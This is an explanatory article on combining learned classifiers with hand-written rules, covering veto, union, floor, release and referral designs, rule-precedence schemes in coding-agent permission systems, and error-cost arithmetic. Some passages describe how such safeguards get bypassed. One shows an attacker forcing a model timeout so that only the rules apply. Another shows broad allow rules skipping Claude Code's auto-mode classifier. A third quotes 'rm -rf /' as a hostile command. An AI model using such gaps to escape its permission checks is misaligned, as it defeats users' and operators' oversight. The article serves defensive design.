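# Hand-written rules placed after a learned classifier: effects on unsafe positives, accuracy and auditability

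## What it means to put rules after a learned classifier

A learned classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes using a pattern drawn from past examples. A training procedure finds the pattern by adjusting the program's internal numbers until its answers match the examples well enough. Such classifiers flag payments that look fraudulent, phishing emails, and requests to a chatbot for something dangerous. A hand-written rule instead comes from a person, who states a condition and what must happen when it is true, as in "never prescribe these two drugs together."

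Many systems apply hand-written rules after a learned classifier. The classifier labels each case, and then a set of hand-written conditions, called the rule layer, can change that label. The conditions are deterministic, meaning that the same facts always give the same result. The rules are usually there to stop dangerous cases that the classifier would have let through, but they usually stop some harmless cases too.

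The arrangement has no settled name. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalog of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, notes that the same coupling has different names in different fields. It calls the version in which a model suggests an answer and rules accept or reject it "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose." It has the model handle perception, language and ambiguity, and the rules handle whatever someone must be able to guarantee, audit or explain.

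In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) examined 173 open-source projects on GitHub in high-risk fields such as healthcare, driving and finance. In 45 of them, a model's output drove a decision, and 40 of those processed the output further before acting on it. The most common kind of processing, with 13 instances, mostly put the model's text into a usable format. Rules from domain experts came next, with 11 instances. These rules kept a car's acceleration within physical limits, blocked prescriptions of incompatible drugs and capped the money that could go into a single stock. The sample is small and covers only Python projects that depend on one popular library, so it is weak evidence of how common such rules are in commercial systems.

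### From score to outcome

For each case the classifier computes a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that serves as an estimated probability. The designer picks a threshold, and the decision depends on whether the score is above it. Arshid and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector that blocks an email only if the estimated probability of malice exceeds 0.8. This detector would deliver an email that scores 0.79 and block one that scores 0.81, though the two may hardly differ. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would block more phishing but also more legitimate mail.

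Whatever the field, a system *permits* a case or action when it lets it go ahead and *withholds* it when it does not. Some systems have a third outcome, *referral*, in which a person decides. For example, one medical project in the GitHub sample pauses until a health professional confirms or rejects the model's diagnosis.

A rule consists of a condition and a consequence. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail for learned components of an operating system as a property to monitor and a corrective action for when the system violates it. In one of its examples, a model that allocates memory must never hand out more than the machine has available. Saxena, Chen and colleagues explain that even a good model needs such a check because training minimizes a statistical measure of error, and it is hard to write every disastrous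 state into that measure. A model can therefore do well on average and still choose something terrible on a particular input.

A *veto rule* can turn "permit" into "withhold" and never the reverse. A *release rule* can turn "withhold" into "permit."

Suppose a hospital's program receives an order for drug B for a patient who already takes drug A, and the two are incompatible. The program passes the facts of the order to the classifier, which estimates the risk at 0.04. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the verdict is "permit." The program then tests its rules, one of which withholds any order for B if the patient takes A. This rule changes the outcome to "withhold," and the pharmacy never receives the order. A *rule activation* occurs each time a case meets a rule's condition, and the program can log it. If the case had met no rule's condition, the classifier's verdict would have stood.

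The rule does not correct the classifier. If the same order comes in again, the classifier will give it the same low score, and the rule will have to catch it again.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, write the same logic as a function. Their subject is access control, the software that settles which user may do what with which data. Let *x* be a request, *a* the action that the learned model proposes, and *H* the set of requests that a fixed deny list covers. The outcome σ(*x*, *a*) is then:

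- a refusal or an escalation, if *x* is in *H*;
- *a*, if *x* is not in *H*.

The rules block every request in *H*, whatever the model proposes, as long as the rule code runs on every request and receives accurate facts about it. Outside *H*, the rules change nothing, so the system is exactly as safe as the model.

### Counting the errors

Each case is either safe or unsafe, and the system either permits or withholds it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table gives the count for each outcome for a hypothetical classifier that judges 1,000 cases, 100 of them unsafe, before any rules are applied.

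| | Permitted | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe cases | 855 | 45 (overblocks) | 900 |
| Unsafe cases | 20 (unsafe positives) | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

An *unsafe positive* is a case that the system should have withheld but permitted. There are 20 of them among 100 unsafe cases, so the *unsafe-positive rate* is 20%. An *overblock* is a safe case that the system withheld. There are 45 among 900 safe cases, an *overblocking rate* of 5%. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the system got right:

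(855 + 80) / 1,000 = 93.5%

Accuracy is a poor guide to safety because it counts both kinds of error equally. Another classifier might permit 60 unsafe cases and withhold 5 safe ones. It would also make 65 errors and score 93.5%, but it would let through three times as many unsafe cases. A system that permitted everything would still score 90%.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If the classifier in the table were given 10,000 cases, including the same 100 unsafe ones, and its two error rates stayed the same, it would still permit 20 unsafe cases but would now withhold 495 safe ones. Its accuracy would rise to 94.85%, although the classifier would be no better. When unsafe cases are rare, overblocks far outnumber unsafe positives even at a low overblocking rate. A veto rule can only move cases from "permitted" to "withheld", so judging one requires counts of both errors.

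In the term "unsafe positive", the positive verdict is "permit". Research on guardrail models, the classifiers that screen what goes into and comes out of a language model, often makes "harmful" the positive class instead, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative". In *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents one such classifier, a false positive is a safe prompt that the model flagged and a false negative is an unsafe prompt that it missed. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guardrail models, follows the same convention. It reports a false-negative rate of 9.58% and a false-positive rate of 9.11% on prompts for PolyGuard-8B. In the table's terms, PolyGuard-8B permitted 9.58% of the unsafe prompts and withheld 9.11% of the safe ones.

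Which class counts as positive can even change within a single paper. *See&Say* (2026), on delivery drones that look for a place to drop a package, treats "unsafe" as the positive class when it scores pixels and "safe" when it scores whole drop zones. High precision therefore means few false alarms in the pixel results, but few unsafe zones mistaken for safe ones in the drop-zone results. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati avoid this ambiguity by using the terms "false permit" and "false non-grant."

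All these counts depend on knowing which cases are truly unsafe. Most tests rely on labels for this, and labels can be wrong. *GLiGuard* reports that a notable portion of its false positives were prompts whose "safe" label was debatable, and concludes that the model's true error rate is lower than its benchmark score suggests. The developers have an interest in that conclusion, but labeling errors can affect any table of this kind, and some of the 45 overblocks may be the labeler's mistakes.

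### Where the design came from

The idea that a simple component should be able to overrule a complicated one has a long history in the design of control systems for aircraft and machinery. Lui Sha described a design based on it, the *Simplex architecture*, in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity." Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the architecture as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

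Simplex has three parts. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, though nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A safe controller can do less, but its behavior is well understood. A monitor tracks the state of the system and switches from the high-performance controller to the safe one when it detects danger. Engineers first wanted this arrangement so they could try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment without risking an accident, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

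Sha's later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting routine that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to prove. The system lets the fast routine rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, then checks in a single pass whether the result is in order. If the fast routine finishes on time and passes the check, the system uses its result. Otherwise, the slow routine sorts the list. The output is always correct, however bad the fast routine is, because checking an order is much easier than producing one.

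When an aircraft is flying, often nobody can say whether a steering command is the correct one, so Sha tests only whether the aircraft would still be within its stable range after the command. Sha writes, "if a command might lead to instability, we always reject it." Other commands are accepted without proof that they are correct. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complex and whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Under normal control, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary controller could handle.

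Nesti and colleagues applied Simplex to neural networks controlling a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover. The rover's monitor was close to a list of hand-written rules, with limits on speed and distance to obstacles. In both experiments, the fallback prevented failures that the network would have caused. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati name Simplex as the precursor of their deny list. But Simplex must keep a second controller ready because a pendulum needs constant control, whereas a program that guards files can simply refuse an operation.

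WalmartLabs, a technology unit of the retailer Walmart, also put hand-written rules after learned classifiers. Its Chimera system sorted millions of product listings into more than 5,000 types, which determined where on the website shoppers would find each item. The business required a precision of at least 92%, meaning that at least 92 of every 100 labels assigned had to be right. Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues report in *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (2015) that learned classifiers alone missed this target. By March 2014 the system had 20,459 hand-written rules, and its precision stayed at 92 to 93% over more than 16 million items.

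Some of those rules were in the last stage, the filter, which ran after the classifiers had voted. Sun and colleagues (2014) explain its purpose with an example in *Chimera*. The classifiers might keep labeling necklace pendants as necklaces because so many necklaces in the training data had "necklace" in their titles. An analyst could correct this by adding one rule to the filter, "pendant → NOT necklace." The gain in precision does not measure the filter's contribution, because most of the 20,459 rules assigned types to products instead of ruling them out, and analysts also placed rules in earlier stages and relabeled training data throughout.

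Most of the analysts who wrote the rules could not program, but they were the first to notice when something went wrong, often after the developers had moved to other projects. It was hard to find out why a group of classifiers had made a mistake, and hard to know whether new examples, features or settings would fix the problem. Suganthan G.C. and colleagues call the analysts' rules "shallow behavioral modification," a stopgap until a developer had time for "deep therapy." Not every rule was a stopgap. For some product types the business wanted certainty, so a rule discarded every prediction and sent the items to people for manual classification.

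Designers use rules rather than simply retraining the model because they can add, change or disable a rule at once, whereas retraining takes time and may not remove the mistake. A rule also applies to every case that meets its condition, while retraining only makes the model less likely to repeat the error.

That reach does damage when the condition is wrong. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati took explicit restrictions of the form "only X may do Y" from five public access policies and turned them into deny-list entries. Of the 23 entries that one author wrote, 16 would have refused requests that the policy as a whole allows. The entries were faithful to the wording, but such a restriction governs only its own section of the policy, and a rule elsewhere grants the same access to somebody else. Language models that wrote entries from the same texts did about as badly, and without a check the resulting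 deny lists would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the access the policies grant.

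## Ways of joining the rules to the classifier's verdict

A designer who combines a classifier with a set of rules must decide what happens when the two disagree or when one of them gives no answer. Six designs handle these cases differently, and each provides a different guarantee. The example for all six is the hospital order described earlier, for a drug B that is incompatible with the patient's drug A but that the classifier scored at only 0.04, below the threshold of 0.5.

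### Veto only

```
verdict = classifier(order)
if any veto rule matches the order:
    verdict = "withhold"
return verdict
```

The hospital program described earlier has this design, so it withholds the sample order.

A veto-only layer cannot add unsafe positives, however badly its rules are written, because the system permits a case only if the classifier also permits it. Bad rules can still cause overblocks, and nothing in the design limits how many.

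The guarantee compares the system with the same classifier at the same threshold. If the hospital raises the threshold to 0.7 because it now relies on the rules to catch the worst orders, the classifier will permit orders it used to withhold, and the guarantee does not cover those.

*Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from the workflow-software company Temporal, combines a language model with hand-written rules for content moderation. The model labels a user's text "safe," "review" or "block." Rules then search the text for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words, and they can only change the label to "block." In one example, the model labels a friendly product comment "safe," but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. The output includes the label and reasoning from both the model and the rule. If the model has already chosen "block," the code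 skips the rules. This cannot change the outcome, but it leaves no record of how often the rules and the model agree that a text should be blocked.

Temporal's program also runs the rules only after the model has answered. If the call to the model fails three times, the program returns an error instead of a verdict. Other software must then determine how to treat the missing verdict.

### Strict union

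A strict union treats a missing verdict as "withhold." It permits a case only if the classifier and the rules both permit it.

```
m = classifier(order)      # may be missing or unreadable
r = rules(order)           # may be missing too
if m == "permit" and r == "permit":
    return "permit"
return "withhold"
```

When both answers arrive, the strict union gives the same result as veto only, so the program withholds the sample order. Unlike veto only, it also withholds every order, including harmless ones, while the classifier's server is down.

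In the pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call "Fail-Safe Union" in their catalog, the strictest verdict decides. Their example is a payment desk that can release, hold or block a transfer, in increasing order of strictness. The rules check the amount against a limit and the payee against a list of blocked accounts. A language model reads the purpose line, where a fraudster may have written that the chief executive approved the transfer by phone and that the clerk should not call back. Handschuh and colleagues prefer this pattern to a vote, in which lenient verdicts could override a justified alarm, and to sending every disagreement to a person, which would give the desk too many cases to review.

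A strict union lets an unsafe case through only if every source permits it, so adding a source never weakens the check. How much it helps depends on whether the sources miss different cases. Rules that check amounts and a model that reads messages can each catch fraud that the other misses, whereas two similar models may well miss the same fraud. In one hackathon test cited in the catalog, a strict union paid none of the 300 invoices it should have refused, while the model alone paid 178.

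The drawback is that the false alarms from all the sources add up. Handschuh and colleagues advise designers to measure how many cases the system holds, and to avoid the pattern where withholding is harmful, as with an emergency call. A hospital that stops all drug orders during an outage would have the same problem.

A single faulty branch in the code can break the guarantee. At the October 2026 hackathon, one system recorded "yes" when it could not reach the model, and another recorded "clean" when it could not read a reply. The rules also need a cautious default. In the catalog's sample program, the rules give no verdict on a payment that has no amount, unless the payee is on the blocked list. The outcome would then depend on the model's verdict alone. Handschuh and colleagues tell designers to add a default for such cases.

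The system that recorded "yes" is also the catalog's example of a failure called *Silent Rule Override*, in which code outside the rules changes a verdict before the rules read it. A function in that system changed the model's "yes" to "no" if a text pattern marked the answer under review as vague, which could only make the outcome stricter. But it also changed "unclear" to "yes" or "no," and silence to "yes." The rules received only the altered verdict, and the only trace of the change was a note in the text that gave the reason.

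Such a correction may be right, but a reviewer cannot tell it apart from the model's own answer. Handschuh and colleagues recommend writing it as a rule that takes the original reply as input, so that the correction appears in the record. If the correction can only make the outcome stricter, it can be added to the union as another source.

### Rule floor

A rule floor handles a failed call differently. It lets the verdict of the rules stand.

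```
m = classifier(order)
r = rules(order)
if m is missing or unreadable:
    return r, with the note "classifier absent"
return the stricter of m and r
```

During a classifier outage, the program still withholds the sample order because a rule covers it. It lets harmless orders through, along with any dangerous orders that no rule covers, including those the classifier would have caught. The floor guarantees that the outcome is never more permissive than the rules alone would allow.

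Suppose 200 orders arrive during an outage, four of them are unsafe, and the rules cover one of those four. A strict union delays all 196 safe orders, while a floor delays none of them but permits three unsafe ones. Handschuh and colleagues recommend the floor when holding every order would do more harm than permitting the unsafe orders that the rules alone would miss. They also want the model's unavailability recorded in the outcome.

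Someone trying to get past the check can exploit the floor if they can make the model fail, for example by sending a message so long that the call times out. They then only have to get past the rules. A designer can reduce this risk by withholding any case whose own content caused the failure and using the floor only for general outages.

Rules can fail too. Google's *Policy engine* documents the rules for Gemini CLI, a program in which a language model runs commands on a user's computer. An administrator can set rules for everyone, but Gemini CLI ignores these rules if ordinary users can change the directory that holds them. This prevents users from adding their own rules to the directory, but it also means that one wrong file permission can disable every prohibition the administrator wrote. Google also warns that an underscore in the name of a connected server can make security rules fail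 silently.

### Release rules

```
verdict = classifier(order)
if verdict == "withhold" and any release rule matches:
    verdict = "permit"
return verdict
```

A release rule doesn't change the result for the sample order, because the classifier has already permitted it. Suppose a better classifier scores the order at 0.7 and withholds it. Doctors had complained about alarms on routine renewals, so the hospital added a rule that permits any drug the patient has taken before. This patient took B last year, before starting A, so the rule matches and the program permits the order, overriding a correct alarm.

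A single release rule removes the guarantee of the veto-only design, because the system can now permit a case that the classifier withheld. A layer with only release rules instead guarantees that it never adds an overblock.

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses release rules in checking clinical notes for errors where a similar but wrong medical term has replaced the right one, such as "atrial flutter" for "atrial fibrillation." Two language models, one with evidence from the Mayo Clinic and the other from WebMD, argue about a note, and a third labels it "correct" or "incorrect." An "incorrect" label corresponds to "withhold." Most of the rules applied afterward can only change "incorrect" to "correct."

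One rule clears an alarm unless at least one of the two debating models named both a wrong term and its replacement. Five others target false alarms that the team saw during development. For example, one applies if the note describes a step that a doctor skipped, with phrases such as "should have ordered," and another applies if the two models' arguments contain three or more expressions of uncertainty. Such a rule fits the false alarms that prompted it, but true alarms can have the same features, since a note about a skipped test can also contain the wrong name for a disease.

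The BLUEmed paper (You and colleagues) calls the layer a "conservative backstop," but the layer is conservative only about raising alarms, and every alarm it wrongly clears leaves an error in a patient's record. In the best configuration, BLUEmed missed 36% of the 311 notes that contained errors and raised false alarms on about 25% of the 286 correct ones (calculated from the published scores). A debate without retrieved medical evidence missed only 20% but raised false alarms on about 71%. Rules that clear alarms would lead to more missed errors and fewer false alarms, but the retrieved evidence could have the same effect, and the paper includes no test that removed only the rules.

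### Correction

A correction layer replaces a forbidden choice with an allowed one.

```
allowed = the options that no rule forbids for this patient
if allowed is empty:
    return "refer"
return the option in allowed with the lowest estimated risk
```

For the sample order, the rule removes B from the list of options, and the program proposes drug C, which treats the same condition and does not interact with A. The rules always allow the program's choice, but no doctor ordered C. If the patient is allergic to it and no rule covers allergies, the program has created a danger that a plain veto would have avoided. A correction layer therefore needs rules that cover every option it might choose, while a veto layer can be useful with only a few rules.

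*Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction layer for intensive care. Patients who struggle to breathe may get a high flow of oxygen through the nose or air under pressure through a mask. A neural network estimated which treatment was more likely to keep each patient from needing a breathing tube. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extracted rules from clinical guidelines and applied them to the network's choice. It could block the choice, replace it with a treatment that the guidelines allowed, or defer to a default or a clinician. If the guidelines allowed both treatments, it chose the one with the lower estimated risk. Lu and colleagues liken this to a projection, which moves the network's choice into the "guideline-feasible set" of permitted treatments.

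A language model both extracted and applied the rules, so this is not strictly a rule layer. The same facts may give different results, and the model can misread a guideline or a patient's chart. Handschuh and colleagues treat any rule a model writes as a draft that must pass a check before it runs.

Three physicians reviewed 20 of the language model's recommendations, which the team had chosen to be challenging. They judged that 19 followed the guidelines but agreed with only 13, so following the guidelines did not guarantee that a treatment suited the patient. They found errors or omissions in 11 cases, two of which could have led to severe injury or death. The model had missed reasons not to use the mask, such as vomiting blood or an altered mental state. The team had put little emphasis on such contraindications in its instructions because it planned to have clinicians check for them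 at the bedside.

The patient outcomes are weak evidence for the layer. Among patients for whom the layer recommended nasal oxygen, 46 of the 188 who received it later needed a breathing tube, compared with 9 of the 17 who got the mask instead. The mask group was very small, and the doctors may have chosen the mask for reasons the comparison did not capture.

### Three outcomes with referral

```
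verdicts = the classifier's verdict and the outcome of every matching rule
return the strictest of verdicts      # withhold > refer > permit
```

If the hospital changes the outcome of its rule on A and B from "withhold" to "refer," a pharmacist receives the sample order and can approve, change or reject it. The program guarantees that no order matching the rule reaches the pharmacy without a person's decision. The quality of that decision depends on how much attention the person gives it.

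The guarantee also requires someone to be present to answer referrals. Gemini CLI has a rule outcome that asks the user for approval. When no user is present, it treats this outcome as a refusal, whereas treating it as approval would permit every referred action.

Handschuh and colleagues describe another arrangement, "Division by Competence," in which the rules decide every case they cover and a person decides the rest. In their university admissions example, the rules admit an applicant with the required English certificate and reject one who failed the test. A third applicant has a score from a different test, which no rule covers, so the file goes to an admissions officer. A language model adds an assessment, but only as a note for the officer. The catalog includes one demonstration run of this pattern and no measurements.

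Handschuh and colleagues warn against using the model's own confidence to choose which cases to refer. For example, a hospital that referred orders with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 would not refer the sample order, because the classifier wrongly scored it at 0.04.

### When several rules match

A case can match several rules with different outcomes. Under *deny overrides*, a long-established method in access control, any matching prohibition wins. *Strictest verdict wins* extends the same idea to three or more outcomes. Under *first match*, the program checks the rules in a set order and applies the first one that matches.

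Coding agents, in which a language model writes and runs commands, use all of these methods. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that when several rules match a command, the company's agent Codex applies the strictest outcome. "Forbidden" is the strictest, followed by "prompt" and then "allow." Codex does the same when one line contains several commands. For example, `git add . && rm -rf /` combines a harmless step with an attempt to delete everything on the computer. Codex checks the two commands separately against the rules and applies the stricter result to the whole line.

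Anthropic's agent Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, regardless of how specific each rule is. If one rule denies all commands that start with `aws`, a rule that allows only the harmless `aws s3 ls` has no effect. This prevents careless exceptions to deny rules, but it also prevents deliberate ones, so the user has to narrow the deny rule itself. Overly broad deny-list entries, like those Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati found, would do the most damage under such a scheme because no allow rule could correct them.

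Docker's agent configuration also puts prohibitions first, but it checks rules that allow an action before rules that ask the user. If a user allows all `git` commands but requires approval for `git push`, which sends code to a shared server, the agent can run `git push` without approval because the rule allowing all `git` commands applies first.

| Agent software | Order of precedence | What happens |
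|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | deny, ask, allow | The user has to approve |
| Codex (OpenAI) | strictest outcome | The user has to approve |
| Docker's agents (Docker) | deny, allow, ask | The command runs |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | highest priority number | Depends on the numbers |

First match is the easiest method to get wrong. Suppose the hospital keeps both its rules in one list:

```
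1. permit    if the patient has taken this drug before
2. withhold  if the drug is B and the patient takes A
stop at the first rule that matches
```

The patient in the sample case took B last year, so the first rule matches, the program stops, and the pharmacy receives the order. Each rule works as intended when the hospital tests it alone. The error appears only in a case that meets both conditions, and swapping the two rules fixes it.

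Gemini CLI ranks rules by numbers that may be in different files. It divides a rule's priority, from 0 to 999, by 1,000, then adds 3 if the rule comes from a project or 4 if it comes from a user. A project's prohibition with the highest possible priority gets 3.999, and a user's permission with a priority of 1 gets 4.001, so the permission wins. Google intends users to override projects, but someone writing a project's file might reasonably expect a priority of 999 to be final.

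A bad order can also make a rule redundant. BLUEmed first clears every alarm for which neither debating model supplied a pair of terms. It later applies five rules against common false alarms, but only to alarms without such a pair. If the code follows the published description, the earlier step has already cleared all of those alarms, so the five rules can never change an outcome.

The order of the rules and the classifier also matters. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user, but the permission rules run first. A rule that allows a command therefore acts as a release rule, because the classifier never judges that command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands. For 5% the rule allowed any command, and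 another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Auto mode ignores these very broad permissions, but narrower ones still bypass the classifier.

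## How a veto changes the error counts

A veto rule changes an outcome only when the classifier has permitted the case. Of the permitted cases that match the rule, let *b* be the number that are unsafe and *c* the number that are safe. The rule stops all of them, so unsafe positives fall by *b* and overblocks rise by *c*. Each of the *b* cases goes from wrong to right, and each of the *c* cases goes from right to wrong. If the system judges *N* cases in all, its accuracy changes by

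(*b* − *c*) / *N*

Accuracy therefore rises only if more than half of the vetoes are right.

Suppose a hospital adds a veto rule to the hypothetical classifier that judged 1,000 cases, 100 of them unsafe. The rule matches 40 of the 875 cases the classifier permitted. Of those 40, 15 are unsafe and 25 are safe.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe positives | 20 | 5 |
| Unsafe-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
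| Overblocks | 45 | 70 |
| Overblocking rate | 5% | 7.8% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 92.5% |

The rule removes three quarters of the unsafe positives but lowers accuracy by one percentage point. Anyone comparing the two systems by accuracy alone would choose the one without the rule.

The rule may match many more cases than these 40. If it also matches 60 unsafe cases that the classifier had already withheld, those matches don't change any decisions, so the total number of matches is a poor measure of what the rule contributes.

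### When a less accurate system is better

Let *C*ᵤ be the cost of an unsafe positive and *C*ₒ the cost of an overblock. The rule saves *b* × *C*ᵤ and adds *c* × *C*ₒ. Total cost falls if the saving is larger, which is the same as saying that

*b* / (*b* + *c*) > *C*ₒ / (*C*ₒ + *C*ᵤ)

The left side is the share of vetoes that are right, which is 15/40, or 37.5%. If one unsafe positive counts as much as 20 overblocks, the right side is 1/21, or 4.8%. At that ratio, any rule that is right between 4.8% and 50% of the time lowers accuracy but also reduces the weighted error total. The hospital's total falls from the equivalent of 20 × 20 + 45 = 445 overblocks to 5 × 20 + 70 = 170.

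The break-even ratio is *c*/*b*, here 25/15, or about 1.7. The rule reduces total harm if an unsafe positive does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as an overblock. A stricter classifier threshold might prevent as many unsafe positives with fewer overblocks, but this would need to be tested.

The 4.8% is also the risk at which someone who weighs the errors this way should start withholding individual cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for donated kidneys, which a program can keep in the normal order of offers or route outside it. If one error has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of β, the choice should switch at a probability of 1/(1 + β). The hospital's rule selects a group of orders with a 37.5% risk, far above the 4.8% threshold.

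Few organizations know how much worse one kind of error is than the other, but they can infer it from choices people already make. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies the same calculation to sending samples to an expert. Sending them at a 5% risk of cancer implies a ratio of about 19 to 1, and waiting until 30% implies about 2.3 to 1.

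Other researchers set the ratio directly. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), which tests language models on triage in Nigerian primary care, assigns a penalty of 20 for treating a patient locally who needs an emergency referral. For a patient who could have been treated locally, the penalty is 1 for a same-day referral and 3 for an emergency referral, which is higher because needless emergencies overwhelm the larger hospitals. *SecureBank* (2025) penalizes an undetected fraud 50 times as heavily as a false alarm and describes the figure as an experimental assumption, not an estimate of what banks lose. Because of this assumption, the 13 frauds missed at the resulting threshold accounted for 650 of the 684 penalty points in the validation data, and 34 false alarms accounted for the rest.

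Because such ratios are uncertain, the kidney study reports its results at seven ratios from 0.1 to 9. For a single rule, reporting the break-even ratio is simpler. The hospital's staff then need to agree only that an unsafe order is more than 1.7 times as bad as a delayed one, not whether it is 10 or 50 times as bad.

The ratio can also be below one, and then a rule that is usually right can do more harm than good. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that stop a simulated robot arm and restart its task when the attempt seems to be failing. One was a hand-written heuristic that measured how long the arm had gone without moving more than a centimeter. Attempts in the experiment failed only by running out of time, so stopping a failing one early saved only the remaining seconds. A needless stop required a reset and threw away an attempt that would have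 succeeded.

With one of the two robot-control models, a needless stop cost about 14 times what a correct one saved. The heuristic therefore had to be right about 93% of the time to break even, but it was right only about 66% of the time (all three figures calculated from the published values). It improved accuracy as measured by the (*b* − *c*)/*N* formula, but made each completed task about 28% more expensive than running the robot with no monitor. The researchers assumed the costs, but the heuristic still lost money when they multiplied the value of the robot's time by five.

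### Theorems about error-detecting rules

Paulo Shakarian, a computer scientist at Syracuse University, and several colleagues have proved general results of this kind. They study *error-detecting rules*, which mark a classifier's answer as wrong if the classifier chose a certain class and some condition holds. A program learns these rules by selecting, from a list of conditions that people supply, the ones that accompany errors in past data. The algebra is the same for hand-written rules, because it depends only on which cases a rule matches.

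*Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) applies such rules to neural networks that infer from GPS tracks whether someone is walking, cycling, driving, or riding a bus or train. One rule condition is a speed above the maximum in the training data. The paper's theorems use four quantities, which have the following values in the hospital example if "permit" is the class in question.

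| Symbol | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| *P* (precision) | Share of permitted cases that are safe | 855/875 = 97.7% |
| *R* (recall) | Share of safe cases that the classifier permits | 855/900 = 95% |
| *s* (support) | Share of permitted cases that the rule matches | 40/875 = 4.6% |
| *q* (confidence, *c* in the original) | Share of those matches that are unsafe | 15/40 = 37.5% |

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, prove that the rule changes precision by exactly

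*s* / (1 − *s*) × (*q* − (1 − *P*))

For the hospital, this is a gain of 1.7 percentage points, from 97.7% to 99.4%. The first factor is always positive, so precision rises exactly when *q* is greater than 1 − *P*, the share of permitted cases that are unsafe, which is 2.3% here. A rule that vetoed permitted orders at random would be right 2.3% of the time, so a rule only has to do better than chance to raise precision.

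This requirement is much weaker than the two above. A rule that was right 3% of the time would improve precision, but at a cost ratio of 20 to 1 it would raise total cost, because it has to be right 4.8% of the time to break even. A reported gain in precision is therefore not enough to justify a rule.

Xi and colleagues also give an upper limit on the gain in precision, *q* × *s*, which is the share of permitted cases that the rule rightly stops. Here the limit is 15/875, or 1.71 percentage points, and the actual gain is 1.69. Their theorem covers rules that match no more cases than the classifier got wrong. The hospital's rule matches 40 cases and the classifier made only 20 errors, but the limit still holds because no rule can stop more unsafe positives than there are.

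Recall falls by exactly

(1 − *q*) × *s* × *R* / *P*

The loss is 2.8 points, or 25 of the 900 safe cases, and equals the rise in the overblocking rate. The designer can cap this loss in advance. Xi and colleagues' selection program adds whichever condition catches the most errors and stops when every remaining condition would push the loss over the cap. When they tested the rules on new tracks that resembled the training data, the loss never exceeded the cap and was often well below it.

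The same team also learned rules that replace a wrong label with a new one, but these worked less well than the rules that detect errors. The detection rules found 78% to 98% of the errors, depending on the network, and at least 98% of the predictions they flagged were wrong. In the main comparison, however, detection and relabeling together raised accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Shakarian and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about relabeling. Moving a group of cases into a new class can raise that class's precision only if the new label is right more often for the group than for the cases already there. A rule may show that "bus" is probably wrong for a track without showing whether "car" or "train" is right. Shakarian (2026), in *Artificial Metacognition*, notes that relabeling helped considerably more in tasks with only two classes, where ruling out one leaves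 the other.

The theorem still applies to a veto, even though a veto involves only two classes. Before the hospital added its rule, 80 of 125 "withhold" verdicts were right, or 64%. Only 37.5% of the vetoes are right, so the share of all "withhold" verdicts that are right falls to 95 of 165, or 58%. A pharmacist who reviews withheld orders will find more false alarms than before, even though the rule has made the system much safer.

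### The cases that both parts miss

The five remaining unsafe positives are the cases that the classifier permitted and the rule did not match. The classifier misses 20% of the 100 unsafe cases. Tested alone, the rule matches 75 of them (60 of the 80 that the classifier withheld and 15 of the 20 that it permitted), so it misses 25%. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the correct figure of 5%, but only because the rule matches the same share of withheld and permitted cases.

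Suppose another rule also matches 75 unsafe cases, but the classifier had already withheld 70 of them. This rule has the same miss rate when tested alone, but it stops only 5 unsafe positives and leaves 15, three times as many as the multiplication predicts. With miss rates of 20% and 25%, anywhere from 0 to 20 unsafe positives could remain.

Multiplying the miss rates of the classifier and the rule is valid only if the rule is as likely to miss a case that the classifier missed as any other unsafe case. Often it is more likely to, because an order that is hard for the classifier tends to be hard for the rule, for instance when both rely on the same incomplete medication list. The product then understates the combined miss rate. It can also overstate it when an analyst writes the rule to catch the classifier's known mistakes, as Chimera's analysts did with pendants.

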